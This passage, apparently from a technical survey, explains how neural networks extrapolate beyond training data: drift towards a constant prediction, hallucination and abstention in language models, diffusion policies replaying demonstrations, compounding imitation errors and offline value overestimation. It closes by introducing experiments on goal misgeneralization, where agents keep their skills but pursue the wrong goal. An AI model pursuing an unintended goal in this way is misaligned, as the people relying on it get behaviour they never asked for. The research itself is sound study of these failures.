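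Less specific structure can also help. Ziyin and colleagues replaced ReLU with $x + \sin^2(x)$, which has a repeating ripple, and the network continued a sine wave with the right frequency but a slightly wrong amplitude. Architectures with a built-in symmetry, such as one that treats rotated inputs alike, are exact along the directions the symmetry covers, but Rocha and colleagues point out that they extrapolate like any other network in other directions. Dakhmouche and Gorji combined subnetworks of different depths, which cut the squared error on a sine from 1.172 to 0.082 but raised it on a tanh curve from 0.0018 to 0.0076.

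### Does only an exact representation extrapolate?

Rocha and colleagues conclude from results like these that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data, and that a fitted approximation is not enough. Their best evidence is that a ReLU network trained on $|x|$ over an interval that includes the corner continues it with almost no error, because $|x|$ is itself piecewise linear. They argue that if too little data or poor optimisation caused the failures on other targets, the network should also fail on targets that suit its architecture. They add that the data must also reveal which function of the right kind is the true one. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if it is trained on only three of them, it won't produce the other forty-seven.

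This account is mostly convincing for unlimited distances. A network whose output eventually becomes a straight line can't follow a parabola forever, however well it fits the training range. Rocha and colleagues allow one exception, which is that if the target levels off, a saturating network can stay close to it without having learned anything about the region outside the training range.

At limited distances the word "only" goes too far. The guarantee that Adcock and colleagues prove for very smooth targets covers approximate models, and it comes with an explicit condition on how far out it holds. Suppose every input ranges over $[-1, 1]$ in training and over $[-\omega, \omega]$ in testing. Numbers $b_1, b_2, \dots$ describe the target, with a larger $b_i$ where it is less smooth in input $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is an overall allowance. Provided the $b_i$ fall off quickly enough, the guarantee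 requires

$$\big(\zeta(\omega)^{2/p - 1} - 1\big)\sum_i b_i < \varepsilon, \qquad \zeta(\omega) = \omega + \sqrt{\omega^2 - 1},$$

and with $m$ noise-free samples the error then shrinks roughly like $m^{1 - 1/p}$, for some $p$ between 0 and 1. Take $p = 1/2$, so that the error falls like $1/m$. Stretching the range by a tenth requires $\sum_i b_i$ to be below about $\varepsilon/2.8$. Doubling the range requires it to be below about $\varepsilon/51$. So extrapolation is possible, but the price in smoothness rises steeply with distance.

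In theory, extrapolation can slow convergence less when a problem has many inputs. With few inputs, methods that still converge very fast outside the data also amplify small measurement errors exponentially, and avoiding this means losing most of the speed. With very many inputs of decreasing importance, convergence is already slower, but going moderately far outside the data need not slow it further. For inputs that matter little enough, the test range can even grow without limit. Adcock and colleagues also trained an ordinary fully connected network, which their theorem doesn't cover, on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. As they added samples, the network's error kept falling outside the training distribution, though more slowly than inside it.

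None of these models is structurally equivalent to its target. The exactness claim depends on the smoothness assumption, and its guarantee ends at the edge of the larger box. But a policy rarely meets inputs arbitrarily far from its training data, because camera pixels have a maximum brightness and a robot's joints have limits. For such a system, it matters more how quickly errors grow just beyond the data, and the asymptotic theorems constrain that only loosely.

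Rocha and colleagues restrict their claim about divergence to networks with unbounded numerical outputs, no normalisation and few inputs. Some value networks, which estimate future reward in RL, fit that description. Most large image and language models don't, and their outputs often drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs rather than diverging.

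## Why predictions on unfamiliar images and text often drift towards a constant

If a network had to ignore its input, it would give the same output every time, and the best it could do would be to pick the output with the lowest average training loss. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this output the optimal constant solution,

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \underset{f}{\arg\min}\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i),$$

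where $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the training labels and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. They propose that when inputs have many dimensions, as images and text do, a network's predictions tend to approach this constant as the inputs become less like the training data.

The constant depends on the loss. For squared error it is the average label, so a network that estimates people's ages from photographs would drift towards the average age in its training set. For cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, it is the list of class frequencies. Most classifiers train with this loss, so if a third of the training images show dogs, the network would drift towards giving "dog" a probability of one third. The Gaussian likelihood suits networks that predict both a value and a margin of error, and its constant is the average label with a margin wide enough to cover the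 whole training set.

A classifier that drifts in this way usually becomes less certain, which is a useful warning. A network trained with squared error returns an ordinary-looking number with no measure of uncertainty. Rocha and colleagues suggest that this may be more dangerous than an output that diverges, because people are less likely to question a plausible value.

### The evidence from eight datasets

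Kang and colleagues trained networks on seven image datasets and one collection of Amazon reviews, then tested them on shifted versions of the same tasks. Some shifts were artificial, such as blur or noise, and others were natural, such as sketches in place of photographs or skin images from patients in another country. The image networks were all convolutional, so the evidence on transformers comes only from the Amazon reviews.

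To measure the size of a shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and recorded the average probability it gave to the right answer on the test inputs. A score of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the two sets apart, and a score of 1 means it separates them perfectly. They measured how far predictions were from the constant with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, or with squared distance for networks trained on squared error. Under all three losses, predictions were closer to the constant on test sets with higher shift scores.

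As the images became more distorted, the networks with a Gaussian loss predicted larger margins of error, so at least one output moved away from zero and towards its constant. A classifier would also become less certain if its outputs shrank towards zero, but shrinkage would not explain this result.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the shift score is imperfect. A test set made up of only one kind of training image would be easy to tell apart from the full training set, even though the network might handle it well. In the text experiment, Kang and colleagues kept only misclassified reviews in the test set to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this choice alone may have produced some of the drift.

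### How the input loses its influence

In a trained network, each layer's weight matrix typically amplifies a few directions of the incoming features strongly and nearly ignores the rest, which makes it approximately low-rank. The features of training inputs lie mostly along the amplified directions, but the features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside them, so the signal from that input gets weaker from layer to layer. The final output then depends mainly on the biases, which are the same for every input.

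Kang and colleagues checked the steps separately on handwritten digits, on small photographs and on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the product of weights and features in the later layers shrank. A smaller share of the features also lay along the directions that the weights amplify. They then set the features at a late layer to zero and ran the rest of the network, so that only the biases determined the output. This output was close to the optimal constant solution. On the two smaller datasets, the trends were similar with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

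This last finding is not something that training guarantees. Suppose the final layer computes $w \cdot \phi(x) + b$, where $\phi(x)$ are the features, and the loss is squared error. The best bias is then

$$b = \bar{y} - w \cdot \bar{\phi},$$

where the bars denote averages over the training set. It equals the average label $\bar{y}$ only if the features contribute nothing on average. That the biases come close to the constant in practice is therefore an observation about the networks that Kang and colleagues trained, and it could fail in others.

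A formula that Pedro Domingos introduced in 2020 gives another way to see why an unfamiliar input receives little signal. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, restate it and extend it to the usual training algorithms. For a differentiable network whose weights $\Theta_t$ follow gradient descent in infinitesimal steps from time 0 to time $T$,

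$$f(x, \Theta_T) - f(x, \Theta_0) = -\int_0^T \frac{g_1(t)\,K_t(x, x_1) + \dots + g_N(t)\,K_t(x, x_N)}{N}\; dt,$$

where $g_n(t)$ is the rate at which the loss on training example $x_n$ changes with the network's output there. The final output at $x$ is therefore the initial output plus corrections from all the training examples. The kernel $K_t(x, x_n)$ is the inner product of the output's gradients at $x$ and $x_n$ with respect to the weights. It is large when a change of weights that alters the output at $x_n$ also alters it at $x$. If the two gradients stay nearly perpendicular throughout training, the example $x_n$ has almost no effect on the output at $x$. A bias on the output is an exception, since it shifts the output equally for every input and so adds 1 to every $K_t$. An input that shares nothing else with the training data therefore ends up with its random initial output plus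 whatever change training made to the bias.

Kang and colleagues also prove a theorem about the shrinking, under strong assumptions. It covers two-class problems and ReLU networks without biases, trained in infinitesimal steps until they fit the data perfectly with the smallest possible weights. If the network is deep and wide enough, each weight matrix comes close to rank one, so it passes on little more than the component of its input along a single direction. The theorem limits the size of the output when an input's features have almost no component along that direction at some layer. It assumes this misalignment and doesn't prove that unfamiliar inputs have it. The published bound also contains a term that approaches a constant as depth grows, so the bound doesn't by itself force the output towards zero. A tighter expression earlier in the proof does shrink with depth.

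A separate result is for a network with one bias, added at the output. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, this bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. If we also assume that those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set, the bias resembles the optimal constant solution.

### Two ways of being far from the data

All this seems to conflict with the unbounded linear growth of ReLU networks. The two results are compatible because "far from the data" has two meanings. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number $\lambda$ multiplies every layer's features by $\lambda$, so

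$$f(\lambda x) = \lambda f(x).$$

Making an input larger makes the output larger, but changing the direction of its feature vector can shrink the output even if the vector's length stays the same.

For example, suppose the last layer receives two features and computes $2\phi_1 + 0\phi_2 + 1$, and that training inputs have features near $(5, 0)$, so their outputs are about 11. The feature vector $(0, 5)$ has the same length but points in the direction the layer ignores, so the output is 1, the bias. The feature vector $(50, 0)$ gives 101, and so does $(50, 500)$, even though it points almost entirely in the ignored direction. Poor alignment with the weights brings the output closer to the bias, but a large enough feature vector can offset this.

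Xu and colleagues observed linear growth by moving inputs outwards along straight lines. But a sketch or a rotated digit has pixel values in the normal range and differs from the training images mainly in its pattern. In image networks, normalisation layers and limits on pixel values also restrict growth in size, so direction can have more effect.

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the results in much the same way, and add that a softmax classifier's probabilities can't diverge. This is true but explains less than it seems to, because diverging scores push the softmax towards complete certainty, which is usually about as far from the class frequencies as a prediction can get. Keeping pixel values within the permitted range doesn't prevent confident predictions either, since Hein and colleagues still got them on clipped noise images.

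### Inputs that break the pattern

Kang and colleagues themselves report two exceptions. One is adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to cause errors. The classifier's outputs were further from the constant on altered digits than on ordinary ones, and the features were larger at every layer. This fits the mechanism, since a search for inputs that change the output will tend to find ones that align with the weights. Newer classifiers are still vulnerable. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) got near-certain predictions from convolutional and transformer networks on almost entirely black images.

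The other exception came from random noise rather than an adversary. When Kang and colleagues blurred images of faces, the estimates of an age-prediction network drifted towards its constant. When they added impulse noise, which speckles an image with stray pixels, the estimates rose away from the constant. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, an input very unlike the training data can still strongly activate a feature that the network relies on, which pushes the error in a consistent direction.

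It is also unclear how generally features shrink on unfamiliar inputs. *DAVIS* (2026), a method for detecting unfamiliar images, relies on the observation that the mean, spread and maximum of most features are higher for familiar images. But *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that, in a range of networks trained on ImageNet, natural photographs of unfamiliar things often had larger feature vectors than ImageNet photographs, although noise images tended to have small ones. The paper adds that an earlier report of smaller features relied mostly on simple networks trained for a very long time.

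Larger features don't rule out a drift in the output. Müller and Hein measured the features before the last layer's weights act on them, and a long vector may still point in a direction that those weights ignore, like $(0, 5)$ in the example above. But they also tested the output more directly, using a standard detector that flags an image when the classifier's highest class probability is low. With its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector also accepted 52.7% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over 44 networks and five collections of unfamiliar images. The figure ranged from 27% for the best network to 72% for the worst. Some of the collections contain familiar objects by mistake, which inflates these numbers somewhat. Even so, the drift seems to hold only on average, and one can't count on it for any single photograph.

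### When the constant is a cautious action

If a network's outputs determine what an agent does, the constant corresponds to a default action. Kang and colleagues tested this on a task in which an agent looks at an image and either names its class or abstains. It gets a reward of $+1$ for the right class, $-4$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

They first trained a network with squared error to predict the reward for each possible action, and had the agent take the action with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, naming any particular class is right a tenth of the time, so its average reward is

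$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5.$$

The optimal constant solution is therefore $-3.5$ for each class and 0 for abstaining. As an image becomes less familiar, the predictions approach these values, and abstaining becomes the option with the highest predicted reward. This happens without training the network on unfamiliar images or telling the agent when to be careful.

The comparison agent used an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy and named the most probable class. The best action for a training image is always to name its true class, so this agent never learns to abstain. The constant its predictions drift towards is the list of class frequencies, and even there one class is the most probable or several tie.

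On all four datasets, the two agents earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the shift grew, the reward predictor abstained more often and did increasingly better than the classifier, which almost never abstained. The reward predictor also came fairly close to an "oracle", a classifier whose abstention rule Kang and colleagues had calibrated on the shifted images.

The oracle shows that the loss is only part of the explanation. Naming a class with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p - 4(1 - p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.8. An agent that applied this threshold to an ordinary classifier would also abstain when the classifier's probabilities drifted towards one tenth. Training with squared error on rewards builds the penalty for a wrong answer into the network's outputs, whereas a classifier needs a separate rule to account for it.

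How cautious the default is also depends on the rewards. With ten classes, if the penalty for a wrong answer were 0.1 instead of 4, the average reward for naming a class would be $0.1 - 0.09 = 0.01$, slightly better than abstaining, so the same drift would lead the agent to guess.

### Defaults in language models

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Under its cross-entropy loss, the best constant prediction is the frequency of each token in the training text. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that the predictions of a small model, Pythia 410M, were closer to these frequencies when the model was less certain. This result comes from ordinary text, so it is only indirect evidence about text unlike the training data.

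Stolfo and colleagues' results also suggest that the drift is partly learned and doesn't come only from a fading signal. Some neurons in the last layer move the prediction towards or away from the token frequencies. Others lengthen the model's final feature vector in directions that barely affect the output. The last normalisation layer then scales the whole vector down, which shrinks all the scores and makes the prediction less confident. The researchers interpret this as hedging, which slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it would otherwise be confidently wrong.

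Most language models that people use have also gone through finetuning, a second and much smaller round of training on examples of good answers. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this changes the constant that predictions drift towards. When a finetuning question concerns something the model already knows from its first round of training, the model can learn to give the actual answer. When the question concerns something it doesn't know, the easiest way to reduce the loss is a "blind guess", the one distribution of answers that does best across all such questions. This is the optimal constant solution for the unfamiliar finetuning examples alone.

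In one test of this, they finetuned two copies of Llama 2 7B, an open model, on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. For the first copy, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. For the second, they were always B or C. Both copies tended to favour the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second copy's approached an even split between B and C.

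In another experiment, which used trivia questions, the finetuning data gave "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, and the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. In a control, the same number of "I don't know" answers were spread over the data regardless of familiarity, and the model gave that answer about equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions.

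Reinforcement learning had the same effect. A right answer earned $+2$ and a wrong one $-3$. With four options, a random guess earns $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ on average, which is better than abstaining if abstaining earns $-3$ and worse if it earns $0$. On unfamiliar questions, the models increasingly guessed when abstaining earned $-3$ and abstained when it earned $0$.

Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, also drift towards a default score on unfamiliar answers. The default was the maximum score if all the unfamiliar examples in a reward model's finetuning data were correct answers, and zero if they were all wrong. When the researchers used reward models to train other models to write factual biographies and plot summaries, scores that were too high tended to do more harm than scores that were too low.

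In the multiple-choice and trivia experiments, the test questions came from the same collections as the finetuning questions, so only the knowledge they required was unfamiliar. The researchers note that models tend to produce nonsense instead when prompts are unlike anything in finetuning.

Training models to abstain when they don't know an answer has since become common, and *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) calls it a primary strategy against made-up answers. But a model that abstains in free text can still make other claims in the same response, unlike one that chooses a fixed "abstain" option. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested language models on concepts that don't exist and included a close reading of 64 responses in which a model abstained. Of these, 23 went on to make specific claims about related concepts, and 11 of the 23 contained false or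 invented information.

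## How extrapolated outputs become behaviour

A final step usually converts a network's output into an action, and in a closed loop the environment's response then shapes the next input. A large error in the output may therefore have little effect on behaviour, while a small one may move the agent further and further from its training data.

### From output to action

In a driving game, the network might score each button and use a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. Suppose the expert in the training data drove straight 70% of the time, turned left 20% and turned right 10%. If the network's predictions drift towards the optimal constant solution on an unfamiliar road, they approach these percentages. An agent that takes the most probable action will drive straight on, whatever is ahead of it. An agent that samples from the probabilities will turn left or right at random on about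 30% of steps. If the scores grow instead, as they can in a ReLU network, the agent may assign nearly all the probability to one button and keep pressing it.

Robots are usually controlled by numbers, such as a speed for each joint, and their software clips each number to a permitted range. An output that would otherwise grow without limit therefore becomes full speed. Clipping can also change the direction of a movement. If the limit is 1 for each of two joints, an output of (10, 1), which would move the first joint ten times as fast as the second, becomes (1, 1), which moves both at the same speed.

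Many recent robot policies use a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise from data. The policy starts from random numbers and removes a little noise at a time, guided by the camera images, until a short sequence of movements is left. It has learned to recover only the sequences in its demonstrations.

### Policies that replay their training data

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that a diffusion policy given an unfamiliar image mostly produced a movement familiar from training, not a garbled one. They trained the policy to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations that each had the cup in a different position. The positions were spread evenly over the workspace, except for an empty square in the middle. A fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist supplied the images.

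They then changed the scene in four ways. They placed the cup between training positions, moved it slowly across the empty square, and moved it out of the fixed camera's view. They also added distractions, from a stray hammer or new shadows to replacing the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog. To measure how far the policy was copying, they used a similarity score,

$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\tau, \tau_1)}{d(\tau_1, \tau_2)},$$

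where $\tau$ is the movement the policy produced, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the closest and second-closest training movements, and $d$ is the average distance between matching points. An exact copy scores 1, and a movement halfway between the two training movements scores 0.5.

Under all four kinds of shift, the policy almost exactly reproduced a training movement. When the cup stood between training positions, the policy copied the movement for one of the four nearest positions and did not blend them. When there were distractions, it tended to fall back on the same one or two movements, and even the cat and dog pictures led to a close copy. (Only the fixed camera's image changed in those tests, so the wrist camera may have helped.)

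The score measures copying rather than success at the task. In five of seven scenes with distractions and the cup in a training position, the policy picked the right training movement. In the other two, it copied a movement from a different situation.

This default differs from the optimal constant solution. A policy trained to predict movements with squared error would drift towards the average of all 30 demonstrations, probably a vague reach towards the middle of the table. A diffusion policy instead falls back on a complete, well-executed grasp, possibly of empty air. An observer could easily mistake that for skilled pursuit of a wrong goal, although a replayed movement is poor evidence of any goal.

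He and colleagues attribute the copying to a mismatch between model size and the amount of training data. Typical diffusion policies have over 100 million parameters and learn from 50 to 200 demonstrations. In a toy version, they trained diffusion models on points from the outline of a star. With 20 points, a large model reproduced those points and nothing between them. With 100,000 points, the same model filled in the whole outline.

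They also built an explicit lookup table, which finds the stored observation most similar to the current one and replays the movement that followed it. With the cup in training positions, the table and the diffusion policy both succeeded every time on the real robot. The table took about 0.009 seconds per decision, compared with 2.65 seconds for the diffusion policy. This shows that lookup is enough for the task, but not that the diffusion policy uses lookup internally. Unlike the diffusion policy, the table can also give no action when no stored observation is similar enough. It flagged all seven distracting scenes as unfamiliar under a strict threshold, while under a looser one it flagged two and matched the other five correctly.

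All of these experiments used small datasets, a limit He and colleagues acknowledge. In the conference version of the work, He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) added two other policies on a pick-and-place task. ACT, a transformer that predicts several actions at a time, produced new movements under shift instead of copies, but it was brittle. GR00T, a large robot model with extensive pretraining, showed a mixture of copying and interpolation. So copying may well weaken as training data grow, but GR00T also differs from the small diffusion policy in size and design, and a single task is weak evidence.

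*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) gives some evidence on the role of the sampler itself. It compares policies based on flow models, close relatives of diffusion models, with regression policies that use the same network architectures. On 28 benchmarks, including some with the large pretrained model $\pi_0$, the flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that need high precision.

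In a task where a robot assembles a small frame and hangs a tool on it, Pan and colleagues nudged the robot off the expert's path and measured how much of each predicted action lay outside the space spanned by expert actions in neighbouring states. The flow policy stayed closer to that space than the regression policy did, even though the two had about the same error on held-out demonstrations. Producing the action in several steps, with some noise during training, seems to pull the policy towards familiar actions, but Pan and colleagues say nobody knows why. Their measure can't separate copying from interpolation, because a blend of neighbouring expert actions also lies inside the space. For robot policies trained on very large datasets, it is still unclear how much of their behaviour under distribution shift is replayed from training.

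### A control example

Whether a default action is safe depends on what the environment does next. Let $x$ be the tilt of a balancing robot and $u$ the push from its motor, and suppose the tilt at the next step is

$$x' = 1.2x + u.$$

Without a push, any tilt grows by 20% at each step. Suppose the demonstrations cover tilts between −1 and 1, and the policy has learned $u = -0.7x$ there. The next tilt is then $0.5x$, half the current one. The table shows what happens if a gust of wind tips the robot outside that range, for three ways the network might extrapolate.

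| Push for tilts above 1 | Next tilt | Ten steps after a tilt of 2 | Ten steps after a tilt of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues as $-0.7x$ | $0.5x$ | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Stays at $-0.7$ | $1.2x - 0.7$ | 0.007 | 6.6 |
| Reverts to 0 | $1.2x$ | 12.4 | 24.8 |

If the output continues in a straight line, as a ReLU network's might, the robot recovers from any tilt. If the output levels off at 0.7, as a tanh network's might, the robot recovers only from tilts below 3.5, where $1.2x - 0.7$ is smaller than $x$. If the output reverts to zero, the robot never recovers. Zero is also the optimal constant solution if the demonstrations contain left and right tilts equally, because the pushes then average out.

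The size of the output error is a poor guide to whether the robot recovers. Suppose a ReLU network continues from the edge of the data with a slope of −1.7 instead of −0.7. At a tilt of 11 it outputs −17.7, which differs from the expert's −7.7 by 10, but the next tilt is −4.5 and the robot is recovering. An output of zero at the same tilt is wrong by only 7.7, yet the robot falls over. Any slope between −0.2 and −2.2 beyond the training range shrinks the tilt at every step.

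Physical limits also affect behaviour. If the motor can't push harder than 0.7, a network that extrapolates in a perfect straight line produces the same behaviour as one whose output levels off, and no improvement to the network will let the robot recover from a tilt of 4.

In the image-naming task that Kang and colleagues used, abstaining earned a reward of 0 and had no further consequences. A balancing robot cannot abstain in this way, because sending zero to the motor is itself an action with consequences. If the robot had a wide base, so that $x' = 0.8x + u$, doing nothing would be safe, since every tilt would shrink by 20% a step. A cautious prediction is a safe action only if the environment makes its consequences harmless, as the wide base would here, and the drift towards a constant does not ensure this.

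### How small mistakes compound

No gust of wind is needed to get a policy into unfamiliar states, since its own mistakes can do it. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert with average probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

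$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^*$ the expert. The chance of making any mistake during the task is at most $T\epsilon$. After a mistake the policy may be in states the expert never visited, where the training error guarantees nothing, so it may pay the full cost on all the remaining steps, of which there are at most $T$. With 100 steps and one disagreement per thousand decisions, the bound allows an extra cost of 10 out of a possible 100. With one per hundred it allows 100, which is no guarantee at all.

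The quadratic bound is tight because some problems reach it, but in others the extra cost grows more slowly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove a bound of $uT\epsilon$ on the extra cost under two conditions. The error rate $\epsilon$ must hold in the states that the learned policy itself visits, and a single mistake must cost at most $u$ extra if the expert takes over afterwards. If an expert driver can get back to the middle of the road within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$.

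The DAgger algorithm aims to make the learned policy accurate in the states it visits. It lets the policy act, asks the expert what to do in the states that come up, adds the answers to the training data, retrains the policy, and repeats the process. But this can't help the policy recover from an irreversible mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that when mistakes are irreversible, querying the expert brings no improvement over plain imitation in the worst case.

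There is also a more optimistic result for plain imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) covers deterministic experts and policies trained with cross-entropy. If the learner picks from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the expert, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$D_H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}, \mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\big) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $D_H$, the Hellinger distance, measures how much the policy's entire runs differ from the expert's. The length of the task doesn't appear on the right. This is compatible with the quadratic bound, which takes the error per step as given. A longer demonstration contains more decisions to learn from, so the error per step can fall as the task gets longer.

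### Continuous actions are harder

Both analyses assume that the policy matches the expert exactly most of the time. That is reasonable for discrete actions such as pressing buttons or choosing words, but a network that outputs a steering angle can get within a thousandth of a degree of the expert and still never match it. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small errors in continuous actions can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and disturbances in the environment die out by themselves.

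More precisely, they construct a family of problems in which a learner can get its average error on the expert's states down to about $\epsilon_n$ with $n$ demonstrations. For at least one problem in the family, the extra cost when the policy acts is nevertheless at least

$$C \min\big\{1.05^{T}\epsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\big\},$$

where $C$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how sharply curved the policy may be. Over 100 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 130. Over 200 it is about 17,000.

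The paper gives a one-dimensional example, adapted here to use the balancing robot's factor of 1.2. Suppose the environment is either $x' = 1.2x + u$ or $x' = -1.2x + u$, and the learner doesn't know which. Demonstrations that always stay at $x = 0$ look the same in both cases. Close to zero, any smooth deterministic policy that fits them is roughly $u = kx$, so each step multiplies the state by $k + 1.2$ in the first environment or $k - 1.2$ in the second. Whatever $k$ is, at least one of these factors has a size of 1.2 or more. For example, the policy $u = -0.7x$ halves the tilt at each step in the first environment but multiplies it by −1.9 in the second. The actual proof uses a more delicate pair of systems that would each settle down if left alone, but no single policy can imitate the expert closely and also keep both stable.

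The result has several conditions:

- The learner has only the demonstrations. It doesn't know the dynamics and can't practise.
- The policy is smooth and looks only at the current state.
- Any randomness in its actions is the same in every state.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that dropping any one of the restrictions on the policy is enough to avoid exponential growth in this construction. Demonstrations that cover the possible states widely enough also prevent it. But if the environment is unstable without control, as the balancing robot is, then in some high-dimensional problems no algorithm that learns only from expert demonstrations can avoid exponential growth, whatever type of policy it uses. These are worst-case results and don't imply that a typical robot arm behaves this way.

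They also ran common methods on their stable construction. During training, ordinary imitation got worse at the task even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Diffusion policies did better, especially when they executed several actions between observations. But over time, random actions, or none at all, beat every learned policy. For the balancing robot, by contrast, imitation is safer than doing nothing.

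*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common practices avoid the exponential growth of errors, each under its own conditions. One is action chunking, in which the policy chooses a sequence of actions and carries it out without feedback. If the environment damps disturbances by itself, a long enough chunk gives errors time to fade before the policy can react to them and make them worse. Many robot arms fit this description, because the policy only sets target positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them. Chunking would be a bad idea for the balancing robot, because an uncorrected tilt grows more than fourfold over a chunk of eight actions.

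The other practice is to add noise to the expert's actions while recording some of the demonstrations. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, so the data include the expert's corrections. This works even if the environment is unstable without control, as long as the expert keeps it stable. It doesn't require querying the expert repeatedly, and on a simulated running robot it did about as well as more elaborate methods such as DAgger. In the example, it widens the range of tilts that the demonstrations cover, so the policy has to extrapolate less.

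### Why value networks overrate unfamiliar actions

Many RL agents choose actions using a value network $Q(s, a)$ rather than a network that outputs actions directly. The value network estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. This favours actions whose value is overestimated. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten estimates is about 1.54 on average. Actions that are rare or absent in the training data tend to have the largest errors, so they are especially likely to have the highest estimate.

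Training then feeds the error back. The usual target for $Q(s, a)$ is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Because the target contains the network's own estimate, researchers call this bootstrapping. If every such update adds an overestimate of $b$, the total error $e$ settles where $e = b + \gamma e$, which gives $e = b/(1 - \gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ that is a hundred times $b$.

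Extrapolation can remove even this limit. Suppose the reward is always 0, so the true value of every action is 0. The dataset contains only the action $a = 1$, the agent may choose any action up to 2, and the value network is a straight line, $Q(a) = wa$. If $w$ starts slightly above zero, the action with the highest estimated value is 2, which is not in the dataset. Its estimated value is $2w$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target for the action 1 is $0.9 \times 2w = 1.8w$, so every round of fitting multiplies $w$ by 1.8. If $w$ starts at 0.1, it exceeds 35 after ten rounds.

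An agent that can act in its environment can try an action it overrates, see that the reward is lower than expected, and lower its estimate. In offline RL, the agent learns from a fixed dataset, so it can't make this correction. A typical result of uncorrected overestimates is that performance improves for a while and then collapses as training continues, and adding more data does not generally fix this.

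By contrast, the reward predictor that Kang and colleagues trained became more cautious on unfamiliar images. It learned from the rewards of every possible action, so only the images were unfamiliar, and its targets were fixed rewards instead of its own estimates. An offline value network that chooses among untried actions also faces unfamiliar actions, and its targets depend on its own estimates.

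In the straight-line example, the estimates grow without limit because the untried action looks twice as valuable as the familiar one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, any ratio above about 1.11 would have the same effect. Layer normalisation tends to keep this ratio down by limiting how much outputs can grow as inputs grow. It can therefore stop the runaway growth, but an untried action may still look somewhat better than it is.

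Pessimistic methods deal with the overrating more directly. Some keep the policy close to the actions in the dataset, some lower the estimates for actions outside it, and some train several value networks and subtract a penalty when their estimates differ. If the update in the example could use only the action 1, each round would multiply $w$ by 0.9 and the estimate would shrink toward 0, the correct value.

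An agent restricted to actions like those in its training data may pass over an untried action that is better. How much this hurts its performance depends on the form of the restriction. If the data come from someone acting at random, forcing the agent to match the frequencies of those actions makes it act nearly at random too. Allowing any action that appears in the data, however rarely, lets it settle on the best of them.

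Most of this protection applies to unfamiliar actions in familiar states, because offline training only evaluates the value network at states in the dataset. Once the agent acts, small errors can take it to states where every action is unfamiliar. Disagreement between several networks might reveal this, but networks with the same architecture and training data may extrapolate alike and agree on a wrong value.

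## Experiments in which agents kept their skills and pursued the wrong goal

In 2022, at the machine learning conference ICML, Langosco and colleagues presented the first explicit demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Their agents played games from Procgen, a suite which generates a practically endless supply of levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising moves. The reward was correct throughout. Between training and testing, the researchers changed only where the rewarded object was, what it looked like or how common it was.

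### CoinRun with the coin moved

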